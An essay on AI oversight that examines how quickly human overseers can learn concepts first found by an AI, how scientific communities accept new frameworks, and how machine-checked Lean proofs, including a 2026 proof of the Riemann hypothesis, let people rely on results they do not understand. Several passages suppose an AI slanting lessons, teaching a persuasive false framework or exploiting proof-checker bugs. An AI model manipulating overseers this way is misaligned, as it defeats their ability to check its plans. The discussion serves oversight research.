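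Researchers disagree about how much practice accounts for differences in performance. *Deliberate practice and performance in music, games, sports, education, and professions* (2014) combined many earlier studies and found that practice accounted for 26% of the variance in performance (a measure of how much people differ) in games, 21% in music, 4% in education and less than 1% in professions. Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, object that this analysis counted competitions and other general experience as practice. When they kept only the studies that met their criteria, practice explained 29% of the variance, or 61% after a correction for imprecise measurement.

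Neither side's figures measure how long learning takes. If every surgeon had trained for exactly ten years, training would explain none of the differences between surgeons, even though they all needed it. Ericsson and Harwell's definition of *deliberate practice* matters more for oversight. They mean exercises that a qualified teacher sets for one student, using methods already known to work, with immediate feedback and repeated attempts. If only a machine has a concept, there is no qualified teacher for it yet.

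*Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) gives a board some reason to be cautious about choosing the fastest learners as overseers. It reviews data on 34,839 top scientists, musicians, athletes and chess players. The very best had progressed more slowly in their early years than people who peaked just below them, and had practised a wider range of disciplines. Selection may explain part of this, because someone who starts slowly needs other strengths to reach the top. The review concerns whole careers, so it is weak evidence about who would learn a single concept best.

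### Sixteen weeks against nine years

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, set out to turn new Navy recruits into expert computer technicians in 16 weeks. Its software, the Digital Tutor, gave students problems on real Navy systems, tracked how they tried to solve each one and questioned them about their reasoning. It rarely gave a correct answer or a direct hint.

In *Accelerating Development of Expertise*, Fletcher and Morrison (2014) compared 12 graduates of the Navy's Digital Tutor course with 12 graduates of a 35-week classroom course and 12 senior technicians. The senior technicians averaged 9.6 years' experience, and supervisors and colleagues had picked them as the best in port.

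| Average score | Digital Tutor, 16 weeks | Classroom, 35 weeks | Senior technicians, 9.6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test (out of 349) | 271.5 | 164.0 | 132.1 |
| Network design (out of 5) | 3.9 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Security exercise | 44.4 | 45.1 | 69.2 |

The most realistic test was two and a half days of troubleshooting in teams of three. The Digital Tutor's teams solved about twice as many problems as the senior technicians and did less harm to the systems. Their total score was 4.2 standard deviations higher, and researchers usually call a difference of 0.8 large. The design scores are weaker evidence because each group had only two teams.

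The senior technicians were probably at a disadvantage on the knowledge test, since sailors on large ships often specialise. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *DARPA Digital Tutor* also suspects that the program taught to the test, because its builders presumably knew what the test would contain. In a later project, 97 mostly unemployed veterans completed an 18-week civilian version. Within six months, all but one of those who looked for computing work had found it, and their median salary was typical of someone with three to five years' experience. This is somewhat reassuring, since employers had no stake in the Navy's test, but the project had no comparison group.

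The most interesting result for oversight is from the security exercise, where the Digital Tutor's graduates did no better than the classroom students and the senior technicians scored well above both. With four teams in each group, the gap between the graduates and the technicians could be chance. But Fletcher and Morrison point out that the developers had found no suitable human tutor for security, so the Digital Tutor's students learned much of it from lectures.

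An earlier Air Force program, Sherlock, trained technicians to find faults in test equipment for aircraft electronics. Fletcher and Morrison report that 20 to 25 hours with it improved performance on difficult, rare faults about as much as four years on the job. Much of the time that such programs save would otherwise be spent waiting for instructive cases. If a fault occurs twice a year, a technician sees it eight times in four years on the job, while a simulator can present it that many times in a day.

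Robert Hoffman and colleagues recommend this kind of compression, which they call "tough case time compression", in their book *Accelerated Expertise* (2014). They also want training to help people remember what they learn and apply it in new situations. The Air Force Research Laboratory (2011) had reviewed the research and brought specialists together at two workshops with similar aims. However, time compression needs a stock of tough cases that someone has already faced.

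### Learning to recognise patterns

Experts often recognise things without being able to say how. In *Perceptual Learning Modules in Flight Training*, Kellman and Kaiser (1994) tried to teach this kind of skill directly. In a *perceptual learning module*, a learner sees many short examples, makes a quick decision about each and gets feedback. In one module, people watched 20 seconds of terrain filmed from an aircraft, then picked the aircraft's position on a chart from three options. In the other, they looked at six flight instruments and decided what the aircraft was doing, such as climbing or turning, or whether an instrument had failed.

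After one to three hours of practice, people who had never flown were at least as accurate as pilots with 500 to 2,500 flight hours had been before practising. They were also clearly faster on the instrument exercises. But the pilots were new to these exercises, and they sped up just as much with practice. Each module had only four pilots, and nobody tested the beginners in the air.

Kellman and Kaiser also gave half of the beginners who trained in navigation the usual advice from flying lessons, such as to trust motorways and lakes more than small roads, but this half did no better than the rest. Each group had only four people, so this proves little, but it fits the idea that people learn such skills more from cases than from rules.

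*Accelerating expertise* (Kellman and Krasne, 2018) reports larger gains from a module for reading electrocardiograms, which are traces of the heart's electrical activity. The module covered 15 diagnoses, typically with traces from 30 to 40 patients for each. It stopped showing a diagnosis once the learner had identified it correctly three times in a row, within 15 seconds each time. Third-year medical students improved from 54% to 86% accuracy in an average of an hour and a half. Junior doctors in emergency medicine had scored 76% before using the module. Kellman and Krasne helped develop the technology, parts of which are patented, so a trial by an outside team would be useful.

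A year later, people who had used the module scored 67%, compared with 58% for people who had not, so they had kept some benefit, but much less than they had first gained. *The acquisition and retention of ECG interpretation skills* describes a web tutorial that raised the average score of 203 medical students from 52.7 to 68.4. Students who took another test two to four weeks later had lost about half of their gain. Overseers may therefore need to be tested again if they vote a few months after passing a test.

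Kellman and Massey (2013), in *Perceptual Learning, Cognition, and Expertise*, argue that perceptual learning also matters in abstract and symbolic subjects. If so, an overseer could train on short descriptions of plans as well as on images. She would still need another way to learn why the dangerous plans are dangerous.

### Learning to decide as experts do

The ShadowBox method trains decision-making more than recognition. Neil Hintze, a battalion chief in New York City's fire department, devised it to prepare firefighters for unusual emergencies. Trainees read a realistic scenario that stops at several points, rank the options at each point and write down their reasons. Then they see how a panel of experts ranked the same options, and why. In Hintze's trial, 14 recently promoted officers who saw the experts' answers scored 86.9 for agreement with the panel after a day, compared with 73.6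 for 15 officers who worked through the same scenarios without the answers.

In *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training*, Klein and Borders (2016) used the method to teach US Marines to deal with civilians without making enemies of them. After about three hours, Marines who had seen the experts' answers chose the experts' favourite option 59% of the time in the last scenario, compared with 44% for those who had not. However, eight of the 29 Marines who saw the answers agreed with the experts less at the end than at the beginning. In a second study, 30 soldiers went from 48% to 58% in an average of 47 minutes, but there was no comparison group.

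These percentages depend heavily on who was on the panel. Klein and Borders began with eight experts and excluded five because their answers didn't reflect the aim of winning civilians' trust. That was reasonable for a course with this aim, but it means the Marines were learning to agree with three people. The study did not test whether the Marines handled real civilians any better.

### Tutors, human and artificial

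In 1984, the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that one-to-one tutoring raised pupils' scores by two standard deviations over ordinary classes, enough for an average pupil to outscore about 98% of pupils in such a class. Later research found much smaller effects. Kurt VanLehn's 2011 review put the average benefit of human tutors at 0.79 standard deviations, which would lift an average pupil above about 79% of those without a tutor. Computer tutors that responded to each step of a pupil's work came close, at 0.76. VanLehn suggested that Bloom's tutors had achieved more partly because they made pupils reach a higher standard before moving on. The Digital Tutor's advantage of four standard deviations is far outside this range, so it would be good for another team to repeat that trial.

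Language models have made individual tutoring cheap. Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 194 physics students at Harvard, who studied one topic with an AI tutor at home and another in an active-learning class. The median learning gain was more than twice as large with the tutor, and students typically spent 49 minutes with it, versus an hour in class.

AI help can also get in the way of learning. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave high-school students in Turkey access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. A version that offered hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127% and mostly avoided the harm, but its users did no better on the exam than students who had never had AI help. Current models are far more capable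 than GPT-4 and may teach better, but they can also do more of the student's work, which makes it more tempting to let them. An overseer who asks an AI to analyse every practice case could finish the course quickly and learn very little.

### What became faster, and what did not

Recognition, set procedures and troubleshooting all became much faster to learn. In each case, the trainers had many examples with known answers, and learners soon found out whether they were right. Sherlock shows that this kind of training can cover rare problems if someone has already recorded them. The trials provide no evidence that people can quickly learn to judge a danger nobody has encountered before, and a superhuman plan might contain one.

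None of the programmes found a way to skip prerequisites. The Digital Tutor taught recruits a lot, but it spent about a week on each subtopic and gave fast students harder problems instead of moving them ahead. When a plan depends on many concepts, an overseer also has to apply each one more reliably. Suppose a plan depends on ten concepts and she applies each one correctly 95% of the time. If her errors are independent, she applies all ten correctly only $0.95^{10} \approx 60\%$ of the time. To reach 90% overall, she would need about 99% on each.

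Some concepts also require people to give up an idea they already hold. For example, most of the medical students' flawed models of the circulation remained after a six-week course. Extra practice cases may not help much here, because people can fit many cases into the wrong model.

### When no human expert can write the course

All these programmes relied on people who already knew the subject. DARPA's developers watched experts teach for half an hour and chose 24 who were good at both computing and tutoring. About half of the project's money went on finding these tutors and having them teach a complete course, which the developers recorded and turned into software. Every trace in the electrocardiogram module needed a diagnosis. The Harvard instructors wrote worked solutions for their AI tutor to follow.

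Experienced human tutors also know the common mistakes, because they have seen learners make them many times. The Institute for Defense Analyses, which evaluated the Digital Tutor, explains that developers of older computer lessons had to anticipate every state a learner might be in, and found this impossible even for second-grade subtraction. If only an AI has a concept, there are no earlier learners whose mistakes a tutor could have seen.

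An AI could write a first version of such a course very quickly, but someone would still have to try it on people and revise it. The Digital Tutor's team tested each part this way. The first week of the course was ready by the first assessment, in April 2009, and by November 2010, 19 months later, the team had completed seven of the 16 weeks. Faster writing would not shorten the time people need to take each lesson and be tested on it. The first overseers to learn a new concept would also be testing the course.

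No expert could supply the answers to the practice cases, so they would have to come from experiments or records. An electrocardiogram module with 15 diagnoses and 35 traces per diagnosis needs 525 answers, which cardiologists can provide in a few days. If a laboratory can test a concept overnight, it can produce about as many answers for an overseer fairly soon. But if the only evidence is how infections change on a ward over three months, the overseer can practise only on past cases, whose records may omit the facts the new concept depends on. A simulator could provide answers faster, but if the AI that proposed the plan also built the simulator, the simulator's answers would need checking too.

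### An estimate of learning times

These programmes support only a rough estimate of how long an overseer would need to learn a new concept. A concept is one step beyond her knowledge if she already understands every idea needed to explain it. The physician was one step from collateral sensitivity, because she knew both drugs and understood resistance. A hospital manager with no medical training would be several steps away.

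A reasonable estimate is that an expert needs **3 to 40 hours of study and practice** to learn a concept one step beyond what they already know. The lower figure is about the length of the ShadowBox course and the longer flight module. The upper figure is a full working week, roughly the time allotted to a subtopic in the Digital Tutor. This estimate assumes that a good lesson and enough practice cases already exist.

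Learning a concept five to ten steps beyond would take an estimated **five weeks to a year and a half of full-time study**. The lower figure assumes five steps at one week each. The upper figure assumes ten steps at eight weeks each, since the learners may be the first people to attempt them and the course may need repeated revision. The eight weeks are a guess, and a concept that conflicts with what experts already believe could take longer.

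Few overseers can study full-time. A physician who can spare half a day a week would take about ten weeks to complete 40 hours of study, and by the end she would probably need to review what she learned at the start.

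## How long do scientific communities take to accept new frameworks?

An overseer might learn a new concept in a few weeks and still not believe it. Scientists have often taken years to accept ideas they could have understood in an afternoon. *Revolutionary Science* lists how long major advances took to make an impact: about 100 years for the idea that the planets circle the sun, 35 for Mendel's laws of inheritance, 20 to 30 for the germ theory of disease, 10 for natural selection and 5 for the discovery of viruses. These figures are rough, and an idea can have an impact before most people accept it. The spread is more useful than any average, because whatever slowed some communities could also affect a review panel.

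### Kuhn's paradigms

The best-known explanation comes from Thomas Kuhn, a physicist turned historian and philosopher of science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he argued that scientists spend most of their time on *normal science*, solving puzzles with methods they already trust. They model their work on a *paradigm*, a past achievement such as Newton's *Principia* that shows what good problems and solutions look like. They usually ignore or explain away results that don't fit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, he thought science needed this conservatism because scientists make progress on detailed puzzles only if they are committed to the same foundations. They look for a new paradigm only when enough serious mismatches have built up to shake their confidence.

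Kuhn held that rival paradigms are *incommensurable*, meaning that they lack a common measure. For example, the standards for a good theory can change. Many people in the seventeenth century thought Newton's theory of gravity was poor because it didn't explain how a force could act across empty space. Coulomb's later law of electrical attraction had the same gap, but by then its resemblance to Newton's law counted in its favour. Observations can change too. A follower of Aristotle saw a weight on a string falling slowly, while Galileo saw a pendulum. Words can also change meaning, as "mass" did when Einstein's physics allowed it to turn into energy, whereas in Newton's it is always conserved.

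Kuhn accepted that all scientists value accuracy, consistency, broad scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. But these values don't settle every dispute, because scientists can disagree about what counts as simple or how much accuracy to give up for scope. If an AI's concept were incommensurable with an overseer's, the AI would have to change her standards as well as her beliefs, and she would have no neutral way to tell whether the new standards were better.

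Dudley Shapere objected in 1964 that Kuhn's account led to relativism. Kuhn denied this and said that a framework's power to solve puzzles nearly always decided whether scientists accepted it. Stephen Toulmin argued that scientists revise their basic ideas more often, and less dramatically, than Kuhn supposed. The discovery of DNA's structure transformed biology without a preceding crisis.

Israel Scheffler, and later philosophers who drew on Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke, replied that people can mean different things by a word and still refer to the same thing. Newton's and Einstein's theories give different accounts of mass, but both predict the orbit of Mercury, so astronomers could check which prediction was closer. This reply helps the overseer most, because she and the AI can both predict how many patients will recover, even though they may describe the infection in quite different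 terms.

### Do opponents convert or die?

The physicist Max Planck wrote in his autobiography that a new scientific truth triumphs because "its opponents eventually die" and a new generation grows up with it. If that were generally true, teaching unfamiliar concepts to experienced experts would achieve little.

Planck's own life is poor evidence for his remark. *Water ascent in trees and lianas* connects it with his 1879 doctoral thesis on thermodynamics, which his professors ignored or rejected. Yet one of them, Hermann von Helmholtz, soon came to appreciate the idea behind the thesis. Planck also became one of the earliest supporters of Einstein's theory of relativity. According to *Planck, Photon Statistics, and Bose-Einstein Condensation* (2007), he let Einstein publish a paper on photons that he strongly disagreed with.

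In 1978, David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested Max Planck's claim that new scientific truths prevail because their opponents die. They studied how British scientists responded to Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859). The great majority had accepted evolution by 1869, and their age made no difference to how quickly they did so. The few who still held out were almost ten years older on average. Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities, overlooks this difference when it summarises the study as showing that age had no influence. Still, most of the older scientists who changed their minds did so within ten years.

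*Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?* calls the evidence on Planck's remark mixed. It cites a study which found that older scientists accepted plate tectonics, the modern theory of moving continents, sooner than younger ones, perhaps because secure jobs made it safer for them to hold unorthodox views.

The strongest evidence for Planck's view comes from biomedicine. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied 452 eminent researchers who died while still active, at a median age of 61. It compared 3,076 narrow topics these researchers had worked on with 31,142 similar topics whose leading figures were still alive. After a death, the number of papers by the researcher's former co-authors fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison topics, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The rise was about 38% for papers that ended up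 among the most-cited 1%. The newcomers to these topics mostly came from other fields and cited work from outside the topic.

Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had used their control of funding or journals to keep others out. Outsiders seem instead to have been reluctant to challenge them. But the study counted papers, so it doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind, and it covers ordinary biomedical research more than scientific revolutions. For a review panel, one member's eminence may be a bigger problem than anyone's age, because colleagues who doubt a shared view may keep quiet.

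### Continental drift, 1912–1968

In 1912, the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once been joined and had drifted apart. Matching fossils and rocks on opposite sides of the oceans supported his idea. But he thought the continents ploughed through a soft ocean floor, and the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys objected that the floor must be about as strong as the continents. Le Pichon (2013) thinks this simple objection defeated Wegener's version of continental drift (*The "revolution" of Plate Tectonics*).

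Oreskes argues in *Continental Drift* that American geologists rejected drift because it conflicted with things they already believed. They thought good scientists weighed several hypotheses at once, and Wegener seemed to be collecting evidence for one. Drift also contradicted a model of how the crust floats that had predicted gravity across the United States very precisely. Many accounts say geologists rejected drift because nobody could explain what moved the continents, but Oreskes says this is false. The British geologist Arthur Holmes had proposed that radioactive heat drives slow currents in the rock below, which is close to the modern explanation, and geologists read his papers widely. In 1933, two geologists explained the matching fossils by land bridges that had since sunk. The fossils were the only evidence for most of these bridges, but the idea largely ended the American debate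 for two decades.

In the 1950s, British physicists studying the magnetism of old rocks found that continents had probably moved. In 1960, Harry Hess of Princeton suggested that new sea floor forms at ridges in the middle of the oceans, spreads outwards and sinks at deep trenches, carrying the continents along. Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews at Cambridge, and Lawrence Morley in Canada, then worked out a test. The Earth's magnetic field sometimes reverses, and lava records the field's direction as it cools. If Hess was right, the sea floor should have stripes of alternating magnetism parallel to each ridge. Two journals rejected Morley's paper in 1963, and for two years almost nobody followed up the one by Vine and Matthews.

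In 1965, Le Pichon, then at the Lamont Geological Observatory in New York, calculated how much heat a spreading sea floor should release. He got three times what instruments had measured, so he concluded in his thesis that Hess was wrong about spreading. The following spring, a colleague showed him magnetic measurements that the research ship *Eltanin* had taken along a thousand kilometres of the South Pacific. The magnetic stripes were symmetrical about the ridge and matched the sequence of reversals that another group had found in sediment cores. Le Pichon told his wife, "The conclusions of my thesis are wrong: Hess is right." By November 1966, the chairman of a conference in New York could not find a scientist to defend fixed continents.

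This was 54 years after Wegener's proposal and about six after Hess's, but only seven months after Lamont presented the *Eltanin* results in public. A successful prediction was the main reason scientists accepted the theory. Tools that others could use helped to complete it. In 1967 and 1968, before textbooks covered the theory, several researchers showed how to calculate the motion of rigid plates on a globe, and seismologists used Le Pichon's model of six plates to explain the pattern of earthquakes.

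The replacement of older scientists by younger ones mattered little to the acceptance of plate tectonics, though most of the people who developed the theory were around thirty. Tuzo Wilson, a prominent defender of fixed continents, changed sides in 1963, in his fifties. Lamont's director, Maurice Ewing, still hoped for contrary evidence shortly before he died in 1974, but his own laboratory had already accepted the theory.

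### Quantum mechanics, 1925–1927

Physicists accepted quantum mechanics much faster, though they had been struggling with its central idea for 25 years. In 1900, Planck introduced the *quantum*, a fixed packet of energy, to explain the radiation from hot objects. *The Anna Karenina principle* (2011) reports that the discovery disconcerted both Planck and his colleagues. Kuhn argued that Planck didn't believe in real jumps of energy until 1908. By the early 1920s, physicists had a patchwork of quantum rules that worked for hydrogen but failed for helium.

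Werner Heisenberg published the first version of quantum mechanics in 1925, and Erwin Schrödinger published another in early 1926. Within months, Schrödinger showed that the two were mathematically equivalent. When leading physicists met at the Solvay conference in October 1927, they argued about what the theory meant, but most were already using it.

Quantum mechanics solved problems that had defeated the old rules, including the spectrum of helium in 1926. In 1927, experimenters found that beams of electrons spread out and interfere like waves. Schrödinger's version used a kind of equation physicists already knew from studying sound and light, so they had little new mathematics to learn. Walter Heitler and Fritz London soon used it to explain why two hydrogen atoms bond. Physicists accepted the theory within two years, before Paul Dirac's textbook appeared in 1930 and far too quickly for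 an older generation to have died out. Heisenberg was 23 when he made his breakthrough, but Schrödinger was 38.

Einstein never accepted quantum mechanics as a complete account of nature, and physicists still disagree about what it means. A community can therefore adopt a framework because it works, even if its members understand it differently. An overseer could also adopt a framework for that reason, but she would need to know that it worked.

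### When one learner changes frameworks

In 1982, the education researchers George Posner, Kenneth Strike, Peter Hewson and William Gertzog applied Kuhn's ideas to individual students. In their theory of *conceptual change*, a learner gives up one framework for another under four conditions. She must be dissatisfied with the old one, and the new one must make sense to her, seem plausible, and promise to solve problems or open up new questions.

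Le Pichon's conversion fits this theory well. In 1965, he understood Hess's idea well enough to calculate its consequences, but he found it implausible because the heat it predicted was missing. After the *Eltanin* results persuaded him that it was plausible, he immediately started using it to interpret the Indian Ocean. The theory also helps explain why a clear lesson can fail. A physician satisfied with the rule that drugs from different classes don't affect each other's resistance has no reason to replace it until she sees it fail.

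Later researchers, including Paul Pintrich and colleagues in 1993, criticised this picture as too "cold" because it left out students' motives and the influence of teachers and classmates. A further problem for oversight is that all four conditions concern the learner's state of mind, so a false framework could meet them. An AI could show the physician cases where her old rule fails, explain a false new rule clearly, connect it with what she knows and give her practice problems that can be solved with it.

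*Defining climate change acceptance in undergraduate science student populations* treats trusted testimony as a kind of evidence, alongside experiments and personal observation, and notes that people often need several kinds before they accept an idea. If one AI supplies the lesson, the data and the practice cases, they are all testimony from the same source.

### What a community has that one overseer lacks

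By the end of 1966, geologists had evidence from ships' magnetometers, sediment cores and earthquakes. Magnetic measurements from the ship *Eltanin* and the cores both showed a brief magnetic reversal that another team had just identified independently. If three independent checks each had a one-in-ten chance of wrongly supporting a false theory, all three would do so one time in a thousand. But if all three depended on the same faulty source, the chance could be one in ten.

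Individual scientists made serious mistakes. Le Pichon measured and calculated correctly but reached the wrong conclusion, because nobody had realised that water circulating through the sea floor carries away much of the heat. A year later, Dan McKenzie of Cambridge, who already believed in spreading, did the same calculation with an unrealistically low temperature for the Earth's interior, 550°C instead of 1,500°C, and got an answer that fitted the measurements. Both were talented experts with good data, and it took other people's work to show where each had gone wrong.

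An overseer who learns from one AI in private has none of these checks. A hospital board could supply some of them by asking two laboratories to repeat the key experiment and a sceptic to design another. Agreement among many people is less useful, because people who share the same assumptions can all be wrong, as American geologists were for decades.

### Was the evidence slow, or the people?

Perhaps communities were slow only because the evidence came slowly. Trefil credits data for the change in geology and says that scientists switched in less than five years once the data came in. NCSE's *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2* says that the crucial evidence was on the sea floor. Le Pichon doubts that science would have advanced any faster if everyone had accepted Hess's idea in 1960. The quantum case fits this explanation too, because physicists could immediately test the new theory against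 decades of measured spectra.

If this is right, a capable AI could save a lot of time by searching old records for overlooked evidence and working out which new measurement would best distinguish between two theories. For example, researchers had mapped clear magnetic stripes off the American west coast by 1961, two years before anyone published an explanation of them.

Oreskes gives a reason to doubt that a lack of evidence fully explains the slow acceptance of continental drift. The South African geologist Alexander du Toit compiled the geological case for drift in 1937, and later work has largely confirmed it, but it had little effect in North America. A patient teacher might also have helped here, by finding out which assumptions kept geologists from accepting drift and addressing them one at a time.

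A teacher could not have replaced the measurements, though. When Vine and Wilson first compared the magnetic stripes on the seafloor with the known reversals of Earth's magnetic field in 1965, the match was poor because the dates for the reversals were wrong. Researchers had to date more rocks and collect more cores. An AI may speed up such work, but its results would still need an independent check. In mathematics, a computer can check a proof before anyone understands it.

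How much time a teacher can save therefore depends on how soon other laboratories can test the idea behind the plan.

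## Can a result be relied on before anyone understands it?

A computer can check every step of a proof that nobody has read, so mathematicians can know that a result is true before they know why. This happened in November 2026 with the Riemann hypothesis, then perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. If overseers could check an AI's plans the same way, they might not need to be taught new concepts first.

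### Proofs too long to check by hand

Checking a result began to separate from understanding it in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the *four-colour theorem*, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They reduced the problem to a finite set of cases and had a computer check them, which no person could do by hand. Critics asked why anyone should trust the program. According to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026), Georges Gonthier answered them in 2005 with a version of the proof that a general-purpose proof checker could verify down to the basic rules of logic.

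In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more space than a greengrocer's pyramid of oranges (about 74%). The proof had about 250 pages and three gigabytes of computation. After years of work, the referees were reportedly "99% certain" but could not check all the computations. So Hales set out to have a computer check the whole argument, and finished in 2014. This took about 20 years of human work (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude had done the same for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

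In all of these cases, people had devised the argument and understood its strategy. They used computers to make sure of the details.

### What a proof checker does

Lean is the proof checker most popular with mathematicians. An author writes the theorem in a formal language in which every expression has one exact meaning, then writes the proof as a series of small steps. Each step must follow from a definition, an earlier step or a theorem already proved. A small program called the *kernel* checks every step and rejects the proof if any step fails.

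To prove that the square of an even number is even, for example, the author starts from the definition of an even number, $n = 2k$ for some whole number $k$. Squaring both sides gives $n^2 = 4k^2 = 2(2k^2)$. Since $2k^2$ is a whole number, $n^2$ is even by the same definition. The kernel has to confirm each step, including the arithmetic. For longer proofs, authors can cite any of the nearly 300,000 theorems in Mathlib, Lean's shared library.

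Finding a proof can take decades, but checking one is mechanical, and the result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how convincing it sounds. An AI can slant a lesson to win approval by choosing which true examples to include, but good presentation can't get a false step past a working proof checker.

A successful check guarantees only that the formal statement follows from Lean's rules and axioms. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard writes in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that people also need to ask whether the formal statement matches the theorem they have in mind, whether the code compiles, and whether it proves that statement without exploiting a bug in the kernel.

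Buzzard illustrates the first question with a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false: $a^n + b^n \neq c^n$ for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and every $n \ge 3$. Lean counts zero as a natural number, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Nobody could prove this version, so the mistake would soon come to light. A mistake that made the theorem trivially true would be more dangerous. If someone accidentally required $n$ to be both at least 3 and less than 3, the statement would be true only because no number qualified, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

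Some statements are too long to check at a glance. The company Axiom used AI to produce a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones. He also examined 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026. For about 38 of them, the code did not include a statement of the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did.

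Kernels can have bugs too, and AI systems have become good at finding them. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean's developers added four more kernels after two investigations of such bugs in August 2026. One of them, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it is consistent if set theory is. Another repeats con-leche's method in a different programming language, because the same fault is unlikely to occur in two separate compilers. Breitner (2026), who supervised the work on con-leche, writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

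### Two results, six weeks apart

The *Riemann hypothesis* concerns the zeta function, $\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \dots$, which mathematicians extend to complex numbers $s$ where this sum has no finite value. (A complex number has a real part and an imaginary part.) In ordinary notation, Mathlib's version of the hypothesis is

$$\zeta(s) = 0,\quad s \neq 1,\quad s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

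The Riemann hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function, apart from the known zeros at the negative even numbers, has a real part of one half. The positions of the zeros determine how far the prime numbers can deviate from their average distribution.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced 377 results, including a proof of the *quasi-Riemann hypothesis*, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis which says that no zero of the zeta function has a real part above some fixed limit less than 1. Number theorists had worked out how the proof functioned by 19 October, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The proof connected existing concepts in unexpected ways and introduced no new ones. Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn, two of the experts working to understand it, had pioneered some of its techniques, so they had little background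 to learn.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean code and a four-page note. He said he had not yet mastered all the mathematics around the argument. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that a version in ordinary language existed but ran to about 60,000 pages.

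The checks on the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis took a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted beforehand, and several separately written kernels accepted the proof. Con-leche took just over three minutes on a large machine, according to Sutherland's log in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The communities certified the result on 21 November. Days later, Buzzard remarked, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026).

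### How much people understand so far

Mathematicians know the outline of the proof. *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026), an online guide, divides the proof into one hard estimate and two steps that experts understand well. The estimate is that, over certain long ranges of $x$, a weighted sum over the primes up to $x$ stays below a limit that grows only slightly faster than $x^{0.5}$.

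If there were a zero with a real part of 0.6, the sum would swing up and down by amounts that grow like $x^{0.6}$, and it would eventually exceed the limit. (When $x$ is a trillion, $x^{0.5}$ is one million and $x^{0.6}$ is about 16 million.) The estimate therefore rules out any zero with a real part above one half. It also rules out any unexpected zero with a real part below one half, because the zeta function's mirror symmetry means that each such zero would have a matching zero above one half.

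People can't yet explain why the estimate holds. Its proof links about $\sqrt{x}$ constructions called theta lifts, or about a million when $x$ is a trillion, and combines them with tools from several other parts of number theory. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Few people can have all the prerequisites, which probably explains much of the difference from October.

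Efforts to explain the proof began at once. By 22 November, Rubinstein had posted *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, a 265-page working guide written with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the estimate to thirteen hypotheses in classical language but proves none of them outright. Holtz (2026) followed on 2 December with a much shorter derivation, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*. Like the guide, it leaves out the hardest part, the proof of a crucial arithmetic bound.

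Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the Lean proof. Their compact edition, posted on 25 November, is about 150 times shorter than the original and passed the same kinds of checks. It gives people less to read, but at about 76,000 lines of code it is still far from an explanation.

On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre for a talk by the number theorist Jack Thorne, the subject of Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling the proof's ideas will take years. Two weeks after the announcement, people could say which inequality makes the hypothesis true, but not why the inequality holds.

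### Is a checked truth enough?

For some purposes, mathematicians can rely on a result without knowing why it is true. Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that they have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". That condition was met when the proof passed its checks, so people can now use all of these results without knowing anything about theta lifts. Hales writes that what matters to him about mathematics is its consistency and its reliability in support of science and civilisation, and a machine-checked proof provides both.

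A readable proof can also be wrong. On the day Alpöge released his code, another mathematician published Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Masullo had written for human readers. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. For anyone who needed to rely on the hypothesis that evening, the code was a better basis than the draft, even though nobody understood the code.

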